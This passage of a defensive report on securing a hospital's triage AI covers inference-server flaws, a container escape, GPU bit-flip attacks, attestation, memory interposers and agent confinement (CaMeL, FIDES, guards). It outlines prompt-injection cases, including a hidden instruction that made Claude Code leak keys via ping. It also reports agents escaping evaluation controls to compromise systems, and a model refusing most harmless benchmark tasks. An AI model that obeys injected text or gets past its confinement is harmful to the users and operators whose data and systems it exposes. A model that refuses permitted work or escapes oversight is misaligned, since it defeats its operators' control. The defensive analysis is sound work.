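3. The attacker sends normal inference requests that read from and write to the private region. That region also holds control data, and by corrupting it the attacker may be able to run code on the server.

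Wiz withheld the details of the last step, but Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) reports a related flaw from the Pwn2Own hacking contest. A crafted message between Triton's processes writes past the end of its buffer. An attacker can combine this flaw with others to run code as root, the account with full control of the machine.

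The official descriptions sound much milder. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) lists nine vulnerabilities and describes one in the Python component as a read outside the permitted memory that might disclose information. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity of the oversized-request flaw 7.5 out of 10 and also mentions only disclosure. Each description is accurate for a single flaw, but an administrator reading them separately could miss that the flaws together might give an attacker control of the whole server.

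NVIDIA fixed the problem in Triton 25.07, released on 4 August 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported it. A year later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) warned of further vulnerabilities in Triton versions before 26.05.

Wiz lists model theft, data exposure and manipulation of answers among the possible effects. An intruder in the hospital's server could lower the category of one patient's letters without changing anyone else's. The supplier's robustness figure would still be correct, because the model itself would still rank the letters properly.

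### The same mistake in several servers

Switching to another inference server may not remove the problem. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that the company Oligo Security found nearly identical flaws in products from several developers. Each program accepted pickle data, which can run code when loaded, over a network connection that required no login. The mistake started in Meta's Llama framework and spread partly because programmers copied each other's code. A file in SGLang, a popular open-source inference server, was labeled as coming from the rival project vLLM.

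In November 2025, SGLang had only incomplete fixes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that helps researchers and software makers handle security flaws, published two warnings about it in 2026. The first, *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), appeared in May, and the second, on six more flaws, followed in July. SGLang's maintainers had no patch ready on either date.

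One of the July flaws let an attacker bypass a filter meant to block dangerous pickle data. According to CERT/CC, another let a remote attacker copy the entire model by using two network commands that start the transfer of weights between machines. A server exposed these commands when it had no access keys configured. CERT/CC recommended keeping the service away from untrusted networks and disabling unused commands. The hospital could follow the first recommendation by letting its inference server accept connections only from the gateway, though an intruder in the gateway could still reach the server.

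### Containers on a shared machine

A cloud provider may run containers from several customers on one machine. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives these containers access to the GPU. In July 2025, NVIDIA fixed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that Wiz had discovered.

While starting a container, the toolkit ran a helper program with high privileges outside the container. The helper accepted settings from the container's image, including LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load an extra library before a program starts. An attacker could put a hostile library in the image, name it in LD_PRELOAD, and have the host run it with full privileges. The attacker's build file needed only three lines. In its bulletin, NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 and warned of privilege escalation, data tampering and data disclosure.

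At a provider that accepts customers' own containers, the attacker could be another customer. A customer who escapes their container could read the memory and files of every other container on the machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system and gives stronger separation, because an attacker must also break the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. The hospital should therefore ask its provider whether containers or virtual machines separate it from other customers.

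### Bit flips in GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks flip bits in a running model's memory by reading the same rows of memory cells very rapidly, which can disturb the small electric charges that store bits in nearby rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first successful Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. The bit flips lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 80 percentage points. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, describes a case in which one flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

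A single bit can do this because of how computers store weights. The common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. For a small weight, flipping the highest exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and is far larger than the other values in the calculation. Flipping the lowest digit bit changes the weight by at most about 0.1 per cent and usually has no visible effect. The attacker therefore has to get the highest exponent bit of a suitable weight into a vulnerable memory cell.

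The attacker also has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which is possible when customers share a GPU. Osborne writes that no software patch can fix the flaw, but operators can make it much harder to exploit by switching on error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits. On the card used in the GPUHammer experiments, error correction slows model inference by up to about 10 per cent and takes up about 6 per cent of the memory.

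So far this is evidence of sabotage, which is easier to notice than a subtle change. If the hospital regularly sent its model a few letters with known categories, it would quickly notice a collapse in accuracy. A hash check at loading would not detect the sabotage, because the file on disk is still intact.

Osborne's November 2026 article also warns of bypasses in server firmware (the software built into hardware) and of counterfeit chips in distribution channels. Both are harder for a customer to check than a software version.

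### Confidential computing step by step

So far, the hospital has had to rely on the cloud provider, whose administrators can read the server's memory. Confidential computing aims to remove that reliance by using the processor's hardware to isolate a virtual machine and encrypt its memory with keys the provider never holds. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or an enclave. The hospital stores its encrypted weights on the provider's disk and keeps the decryption key elsewhere.

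1. **Measured start-up.** The processor starts the protected virtual machine and computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads. A typical scheme starts from a fixed value M₀ and combines the hashes in order:

   Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ)).

Here cᵢ is the i-th component, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Changing a component or the loading order changes the final value. Software that loads later can add to the record but can't restore an earlier value.

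2. **Signed report.** The hospital's key service sends a fresh random number, so that an attacker can't reuse an old report. The processor and the GPU each return signed measurements that include the number. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that the GPU signs with a private key fused into the chip at manufacture, which software never sees.

3. **Comparison with expected values.** A verification service checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers and compares the measurements with those of approved software.

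4. **Release of the key.** If everything matches, the key service encrypts the decryption key so that only this virtual machine can read it. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and begins to accept letters over an encrypted connection.

Producing and verifying the signed report is called remote attestation. NVIDIA notes that this usually happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow individual requests.

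The decision to release a key can depend on more than hardware evidence. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) proposes a policy engine that checks all the required evidence, such as hardware reports and signatures from data owners, and issues an approval for one operation. A separate guardian holds the protected data or model and acts only on that approval. The hospital could therefore add a requirement, such as the consent of its data protection officer, without changing the guardian that holds the weights.

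Remote attestation also depends on where the expected values come from. A white paper by Anthropic on confidential inference counts the environment for building the enclave's software as part of the system, along with the service itself and the procedure for supplying the model. If an attacker inserts code during the build and the hospital approves the result, the hostile version will match the expected values.

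### What an attestation report proves

NEAR AI sells a confidential inference service that uses Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. NEAR AI promises that the machine's operator can't access the code or data in the protected area. Its software for customers handles encryption, keys and attestation automatically.

In November 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang and ran code inside one of NEAR AI's inference servers. According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), the attacker could have observed requests as the server processed them on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had accessed stored private conversations or uploaded files. The Block does not identify the flaw, so it may or may not be one of those CERT/CC had published.

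The attacker's code ran inside the protected area, where the server must decrypt requests to answer them, so the attacker did not need to break the encryption. Attestation would not have revealed the attack. A report made at start-up shows that the machine loaded the approved version of SGLang, which remains true after an attacker exploits a flaw in that version.

A valid attestation report proves that a particular set of programs started on genuine hardware with its protection switched on. If the measurement includes the model file, the report also shows which weights the machine loaded. The report can't show that the programs are free of flaws or that the model behaves well, so a machine that loads a backdoored model can still produce a valid report.

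Confidential computing removes the provider's administrators and the host operating system from the trusted computing base. It keeps the inference server and adds the processor makers and the verification service. This can be a good exchange for the hospital, since hundreds of people may have access to a cloud provider's systems. But it doesn't protect against the most exposed part, the program that handles letters from strangers.

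The rest of the NEAR AI breach involved systems around the enclave. The attacker took account details of about 100 users through an internal system behind a retired chat feature, and accessed 18 agents on an older deployment outside the confidential environment. Two customers' access keys appeared in logs. NEAR AI has since promised to examine the inference software and surrounding services as rigorously as the enclave.

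Attestation can still help after someone finds a flaw. If the hospital removes the vulnerable version from its list of expected values, its key service will not release the key to the weights to any server that starts with that version. Servers already running keep the key, so the hospital must restart them too.

Who checks the report also matters. NEAR AI publishes its code and configurations so that outsiders can compare them with what is running. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices, the user's device does the check automatically and sends a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

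### The cost in speed

Estimates of how much confidential computing reduces throughput (tokens produced per second) differ widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a loss of 4 to 8 per cent on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, and the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) recorded larger losses, of about 15 and 17.5 per cent, for two models on a rented H100. The paper reports these as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides the gap by confidential throughput rather than normal throughput.

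| Study | GPU | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, well configured | about 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, unmodified software | 30–40% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |

Asad and Grunseid explain much of the spread. The GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed, but each command the processor sends to it takes about 12 microseconds longer because the command channel is encrypted. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per token step, the step took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. When they bundled the commands into one, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it. A hospital that only switches the protection on may therefore see a far larger slowdown than one whose engineers also tune the software.

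The lowest figures come from companies with an interest in the technology. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, but they compared the two modes on the same machine and report both good and bad results. NVIDIA advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, but its own table shows performance that high in only two of 14 settings.

An average loss can also understate the slowdown under heavy load. In the test on the rented H100, the larger model reached its limit sooner with protection on. With 32 requests in progress, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds in normal mode. That delay would be acceptable for the hospital's letters, which can wait a minute, but a chatbot's users would notice it.

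### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 show that Asad and Grunseid were too optimistic in saying, without testing it, that confidential computing keeps out people with physical access. In each attack, researchers placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory chips.

The attacks exploit a trade-off in how server processors encrypt memory. Under a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone who watches the connection to memory can't read the data directly, but can see when a value repeats. Earlier Intel processors prevented this with extra counters and integrity checks, which were practical only for a small protected area of memory. Manufacturers dropped these features to protect the hundreds of gigabytes that servers need.

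- *Battering RAM*, by researchers at KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham, used an interposer costing about $50. It behaves normally at start-up and later redirects memory addresses, which lets the attacker read or replace protected data on Intel and AMD systems with DDR4 memory.
- *WireTap*, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes the memory traffic. Its authors recovered an Intel attestation key with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000.
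- *TEE.fail*, by a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to the newest Intel and AMD protections.

An attacker who steals an attestation key can sign a false report that a machine is protected. The hospital's key service would check the signature, find the expected measurements and send its decryption key to the attacker. TEE.fail showed that an attacker could also defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection this way, running AI workloads without protection while customers received apparently valid attestation evidence.

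Intel and AMD replied that their products' stated protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind, and AMD did not plan a fix. NVIDIA pointed to physical security as an additional control. These replies are consistent with the companies' documentation, but customers who read only that "the operator cannot see the data" could reasonably have expected protection against such attacks, because the operator has physical access to the servers.

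A software update can't replace the encryption circuits in processors already in use, so the weakness will probably last as long as those machines do. The attacker needs physical access to the server and time to fit the interposer, both of which are much harder to get in a guarded data centre than in a small hosting company's rented room. An attestation report normally doesn't show where the machine is, so the hospital would have to confirm its location separately, through a contract and inspections.

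### Stolen weights and RAND's five levels

A thief who copies the hospital's weights may recover parts of old letters from them and can attack the urgency model directly instead of practising on the base model. The loss is greater for a company that develops powerful models, because whoever has the weights can remove the safeguards through further training, and the company can't take the copy back.

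The size of a model's file offers some protection against theft. An eight-billion-parameter model with two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about two minutes. If the operator limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the transfer takes about four and a half hours, or 23 days for a model with a trillion parameters. The limit would still allow a couple of hundred long text answers per second. It therefore gives the developer of a very large model time to notice a theft, but it helps the hospital much less.

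*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways of attacking model weights and sets out a scale of security levels (SLs) for protecting them. Each level should be likely to stop a stated class of attacker, which RAND describes by the size of the operation it could mount.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Several days, $1,000 |
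| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A top state agency in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Security claims are easier to assess when they refer to this scale, because each level specifies the kind of attacker to be stopped. A developer that says only that its weights are "securely stored" could mean anything from SL1 upwards. But the levels describe intended protection, and nobody can test SL5 by mounting a billion-dollar attack, so assessors have to judge the design and try smaller attacks on parts of it.

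Developers have not publicly claimed to reach the top RAND security levels. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it described controls, including limits on outgoing traffic, against criminal groups and other non-state attackers. It did not claim that these would withstand the most capable states. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how much protection a model needs as its abilities grow, but these recommendations don't show that the company has reached those levels.

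*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from RAND, the security company Irregular and other organisations, argues that AI companies face state threats that no company can handle alone. If that is right, a developer can't credibly claim SL5 through its own efforts, and perhaps not SL4 either. The leaders and specialists consulted for the study, more than 20 in all, ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states as the top priority, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

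Such a module would have to protect the weights from someone in possession of the hardware, so it would address the weakness that the 2025 attacks exposed. Gekker and colleagues list it as still to be designed and built. Until it exists, a developer that wants to protect its weights from a state has to guard the building and vet the staff as well as encrypt the memory.

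## Permissions, information-flow control and independent guards

A letter from a stranger can mislead the hospital's model even when the model file is genuine and the server runs only approved software. Engineers can train the model to resist being misled, or limit what it can do when it is misled. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues, resistance is not enough, and the system should confine the untrusted model much as an operating system confines a program that may be hostile.

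### Principles for confining an agent

An agent is a model that acts by calling tools. Its action boundary consists of the interfaces through which it reads files, runs commands, contacts other computers or changes stored data. The model may propose any action, but a reference monitor outside the model checks each proposal against the policy before the action runs. The check is the same whether a forbidden proposal results from an injected instruction, a mistake, a backdoor or an objective the developers did not intend.

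The monitor's protection depends on four principles, all much older than language models:

- Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. The hospital's model needs to book an appointment for the patient in the letter, but it has no need to search other patients' records.
- Complete mediation means that every request passes through the monitor. If the booking tool also accepts requests from an old web form that skips the check, the policy protects nothing.
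- Protection of the trusted computing base means that the model can't alter the monitor, the policy or the software that enforces them, as the coding assistant Amp could when it edited its own settings. Engineers have to assume that the model may attack any interface it can reach.
- Secure information flow means that data goes only where the policy allows, even after a permitted component has read it. The model may read a record to rank a letter, but the record must not end up in an email to a stranger.

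*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that people are a weak link. A clerk who has approved fifty harmless requests in a row may well approve the next one without reading it, so asking a person to confirm every action is a poor substitute for a policy.

### Eleven attacks on working agents

The same paper examines eleven attacks that security researchers demonstrated on commercial AI products in 2024 and 2025. All eleven violated secure information flow, and at least six violated least privilege. Fewer involved incomplete mediation, a monitor or policy that the agent could alter, or human error. The exact counts are uncertain because the paper's table and text classify three attacks differently.

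One of the attacks was on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A researcher hid an instruction in a code file, and the agent followed it when it read the file. It opened another file that held secret access keys and then ran "ping", a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. To contact a named machine, a computer first looks up the name through a server run by the name's owner. The agent put the secret in a name the attacker owned, so the lookup delivered it to the attacker. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had exempted ping.

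A stricter list would have stopped this attack, but lists of dangerous commands tend to be incomplete. A rule that no secret key may leave the machine is better because nobody has to think of ping in advance. But the monitor must still detect that ping sends data, which it can't do if it checks only the names of commands.

The eleven cases show that the principles explain real attacks, but not how many attacks the principles would prevent in practice, because the researchers chose the cases and worked out the missing protection afterwards.

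### The difficulty of writing a policy

The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent receives a new task with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to open issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, and comment that the work is done. A least-privilege policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but block everything else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and its context, the text it works from, now includes comments from strangers. Starting again with an empty context is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

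The user's words must be turned into exact rules. Existing systems often have another language model do this without checking the result, which makes the policy itself unreliable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a stricter test, in which the formal rules must lead to the same decision as the original wording in every situation the agent could reach. It acknowledges that no program can fully check this, because a phrase such as "do not share sensitive data" doesn't define "sensitive". Villa and colleagues point out that proposals for agent permissions are also difficult to compare because they lack a shared formal basis.

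Policies must also apply at a level where actions have a clear meaning. A rule about mouse clicks is nearly useless, since the same click can close a window or delete a file. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks a browser agent's web requests instead. A request to post a comment looks the same whichever buttons the agent pressed.

This objection is strongest for general assistants. The hospital's agent does one job thousands of times a year, so its engineers can write the rules once and have clinicians review them.

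### A plan fixed before the agent reads the letter

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an agent between two language models. A planning model sees only trusted instructions and chooses the actions, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues that builds on this idea. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

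1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, the software that executes the program, carries out the steps. It stores each tool's output in a variable, which the planning model never sees.
3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in another variable.
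4. Each variable has tags that record where its value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the policy and refuses the call if they don't satisfy it.

An instruction hidden in a letter can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model finished the plan before anything read the letter. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can still influence which planned branch the program takes. If the plan says "book if the letter is a referral, otherwise file it", a deceptive letter may cause a booking, but it can't make the program send an email, because neither branch includes one.

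Willison's separation alone does not protect the data passed to a correctly chosen tool. A plan to email a summary to an address found in a document has the right steps, but whoever wrote the document chooses the recipient. CaMeL's tags are meant to catch such cases.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control means labelling data by source and sensitivity and enforcing rules on where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES, a Microsoft system that does this while the agent is working. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which records whether an untrusted source could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

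When a program combines two pieces of data x and y, the result has only the readers that both allow, and anyone who could have written either could have influenced it:

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y).

Suppose the referring doctor, the clerks and the clinicians may read a letter, but only the clerks and clinicians may read the patient's hospital record. Only the clerks and clinicians may then read a summary of both, so the agent is not allowed to send it to the referring doctor.

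FIDES's planning model chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole plan in advance, and the system controls what that model sees. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also read the variable, but the conversation then takes on the more restrictive label.

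Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for deciding whether to allow an action. An action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if trusted data alone determined the choice of tool and its inputs. A message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. Engineers can relax the first rule for particular inputs, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message body.

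These rules cover direct movements of data, but an observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something confidential. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would bar the agent from almost any visible action after it reads a secret.

### A referral letter with a hidden instruction

Suppose a letter to the hospital contains a line of white text on a white background. It instructs the reader to email the patient's full record to an outside address and to treat the case as urgent. The hospital's standing instruction, which is trusted, is to rank each letter, book an appointment and confirm it. A planning model could turn this into five steps:

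1. Store the text of the letter in a variable with an untrusted label.
2. Find the referral in the hospital's own register, and pass the letter to a clerk if there is none.
3. Give the letter and a few lines of the record to the quarantined model, which must answer "urgent", "soon" or "routine".
4. Book a free slot in that category for the patient named in the register.
5. Send a confirmation to the address in the register.

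The hidden line reaches only the quarantined model, which has no email tool and can return only one of three words. No step in the plan sends a record anywhere. If an engineer later adds a step that emails a summary to the address in the letter, the monitor refuses to send it. The summary draws on the record, so its label allows only hospital staff to read it.

The attacker can still influence the category. A choice among three answers carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, which is far too little for a password or a new command but enough to move a patient up or down the queue. The monitor would not block this, because "urgent" is a valid answer.

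Step 4 also breaks the strict rule about consequential actions. The category comes from an outsider's letter, so it is labelled untrusted, and the monitor would refuse every booking. This is an example of a familiar objection to information-flow control, that labels spread to everything. Language models make the problem worse because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used. The safe assumption is therefore that every output takes on the restrictions of all the inputs. After a day's work, an agent's entire memory might be labelled untrusted and secret.

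FIDES limits the spread by keeping restricted data in variables and by including the type of an answer in its label. The hospital's policy could permit an untrusted value to choose a slot if the value is one of three fixed words, while still refusing untrusted free text. Security engineers call such an exception an endorsement. An exception for secrets, such as telling a patient the date of an appointment, is a declassification. Each exception needs careful review, since an attacker will look for one that is too broad. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests measuring how much each input influenced an output, so that a label could record the degree of influence, but presents this as a research problem.

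### Agents that pass work to one another

The hospital might later divide the work between a triage agent and a booking agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail in this arrangement even if every agent uses it. They built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants from a database that contained a planted instruction. The first two agents treated the instruction as data and kept to their plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

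They also prove that this weakness is general. The proof assumes that users can ask any agent to fetch something with one tool and pass the result to another, which is an ordinary request. Under that assumption, a multi-agent system lacks control-flow integrity as a whole if a parent agent calls other agents as tools and at least one tool returns untrusted data.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a trusted message and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so that output must be passed in the variables with its tags attached. The triage agent could send "book a slot in the given category" along with a variable containing the category, and the letter would not reach the booking agent's planning model.

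The existing software doesn't yet fully enforce this. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to false and changes it to true only if the letter mentions chest pain. If the letter doesn't mention it, "urgent" stays false, and the interpreter may still treat that value as trusted even though the letter determined it. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw from CaMeL. Its design also covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes requests from one parent.

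### Security gained and usefulness lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent with no policy and none against FIDES with its policy switched on. The count of zero excludes attacks that only altered the wording of a result, which the policy did not forbid. A letter that misleads the model about urgency would be excluded too.

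The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| AgentDojo setting | Basic agent, no policy | Basic agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent under the same kind of policy. A customer who now has no policy would see average completion fall from 84 to 50 per cent. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o mishandling variables. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 per cent with GPT-4o.

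Other failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy is designed to prevent. The loss of usefulness therefore depends on the job. In 95 per cent of the office tasks, the agent did not need to read the data before deciding which tools to call. The hospital's task is similar, because nearly every letter goes through the same five steps.

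Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement, without extra data policies.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
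| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About nine of 4,745 attacks succeeded against individual CaMeL agents, and all of them worked by crossing from one agent to another. The zero success rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because the benchmark's attacks were not designed to defeat CaMeL. GPT-5.5 scored zero even without protection, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking that as general robustness. The argument that injected text can't change the plan is a stronger reason to trust multi-CaMeL, because it also covers untried attacks, provided the interpreter enforces the separation correctly. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, also reports low success rates against CaMeL.

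Task completion fell less with stronger models. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. In several cases, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued with that data. The hospital would have the same problem if a letter referred to an attached scan and the plan had no step for opening it.

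CaMeL also requires engineers to describe the exact format of every tool's output, since the planning model can't look at a sample. It was significantly slower than simple filters in the tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026), partly because writing a program takes longer than naming the next tool.

Newer designs try to recover some of what these restrictions take away. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) has the planner take labels into account when choosing steps, so that it needs human approval less often. *CaMeLoT* checks a plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. Such rules can also require that something eventually happens, which would suit the hospital's requirement that a clinician see every possibly urgent letter.

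### What only the model can do

Critics of the untrusted-model position argue that robust models may be enough, and that outside controls are expensive and get in the way. They have a good case on some points, since defences in the model do stop many attacks. The monitor then has fewer forbidden actions to block, and staff have fewer blocked actions to handle.

The hospital's first concern is that an urgent case will wait too long. The model's own resistance matters a great deal here, because no permission or label can show that "routine" is the wrong answer for a particular letter. Only something that understands the letter can do that, whether the model, a second model or a clinician.

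Defences in the model can reduce usefulness as well. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in Peters-Gill's tests, possibly because the benchmark's simulated environment resembled an attack.

If the hospital relies only on the model, the same model has to interpret the request, judge whether an action is permitted, and carry it out. A text that corrupts its interpretation can then corrupt its judgement too. Adaptive attackers have also defeated most published model-level defences. Enforcement outside the model is clearly better for preventing leaks and false bookings, because the hospital can state the rules against them exactly. For ranking letters, the hospital needs a robust model and human review.

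Some products already combine model-based checks with fixed controls. Claude Code, for example, uses a model to assess proposed actions, alongside fixed permission rules and an optional sandbox that limits which files and networks the agent can reach.

### Can software contain a capable model?

A more serious objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find flaws in whatever confines it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past the controls on an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face and to OpenAI itself, without any outside attacker directing them.

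*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident shows a failure to apply the principles across the whole boundary, not that containment is impossible. Explicit policies also have advantages over training. Engineers can trace each decision to a rule, and can check the rules and the enforcing software against a specification. If they remove a permission and the enforcement works, everything that was forbidden before stays forbidden. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, since fixing one weakness may open another.

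This reply is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the enforcement working. The flaws in inference servers and container software described earlier were in the kind of program that has to confine an agent, and some of those programs had known flaws for months. A capable model could search for such flaws faster than a human attacker. The enforcing software should therefore be small, and the agent should have as few routes to it as possible. The hospital's agent would get a booking tool that accepts a referral number and one of three categories, but no general access to a command line or the internet.

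### Guards for machines that move

A guard is a separate mechanism that checks or overrides a learned component's output before it takes effect. In a car or an aircraft, refusing an action isn't always safe, because the machine is already moving, so engineers add a guard that can take over. This guard has a monitor that compares the machine's state with a safety limit, a switch that disconnects the learned controller when the limit is close, and a simpler backup controller that brings the machine to a safe state.

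Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed region of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. The switch has to act early enough for the backup to succeed. Suppose the aircraft is flying straight towards the boundary at speed v, the backup takes t seconds to respond and then slows the aircraft at a rate a, and m is a safety margin. The switch must act while the distance to the boundary is still at least

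vt + v²/(2a) + m.

At 20 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a margin of 10 metres, that distance is 10 + 40 + 10, or 60 metres. The calculation doesn't involve the learned controller. A backdoored or misled controller can fly the aircraft badly within the region, but it can't take the aircraft outside unless the guard also fails. The guard's navigation signal becomes part of the trusted computing base, so an attacker who can falsify that signal can defeat the guard.

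Bloomfield and Rushby see this as one end of a range of approaches. Under what they call the dependability perspective, engineers trust learned parts as little as possible and rely on simpler parts that they can fully understand. Under the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to assure the learned parts themselves through careful training, fine-tuning, internal safeguards and examination. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability perspective because nobody understands the inner workings of a large trained model well enough to justify very strong claims about it. They also argue that work under the trustworthiness perspective is often unrealistic about possible harms and about how much confidence is needed. But they consider both perspectives useful, and a real system's safety argument may rely partly on each.

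### When the guard needs learned perception

A self-driving car has no fixed boundary to stay behind, so its guard needs the positions of pedestrians, and the only good way to find them is usually another learned component. Checking a planned manoeuvre against the laws of motion is straightforward, but the check cannot protect a pedestrian the car has not detected.

A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 shows how perception can fail over several seconds. An Uber test car's sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then alternated between "other" and vehicle for about a second before settling on a bicycle. It later changed the classification twice more. The system never correctly predicted her path, and a guard relying on the same perception data would have lacked that information too.

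Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways of arranging the parts. The table gives five of them.

| Arrangement | How the guard perceives the road | Assurance for the whole system |
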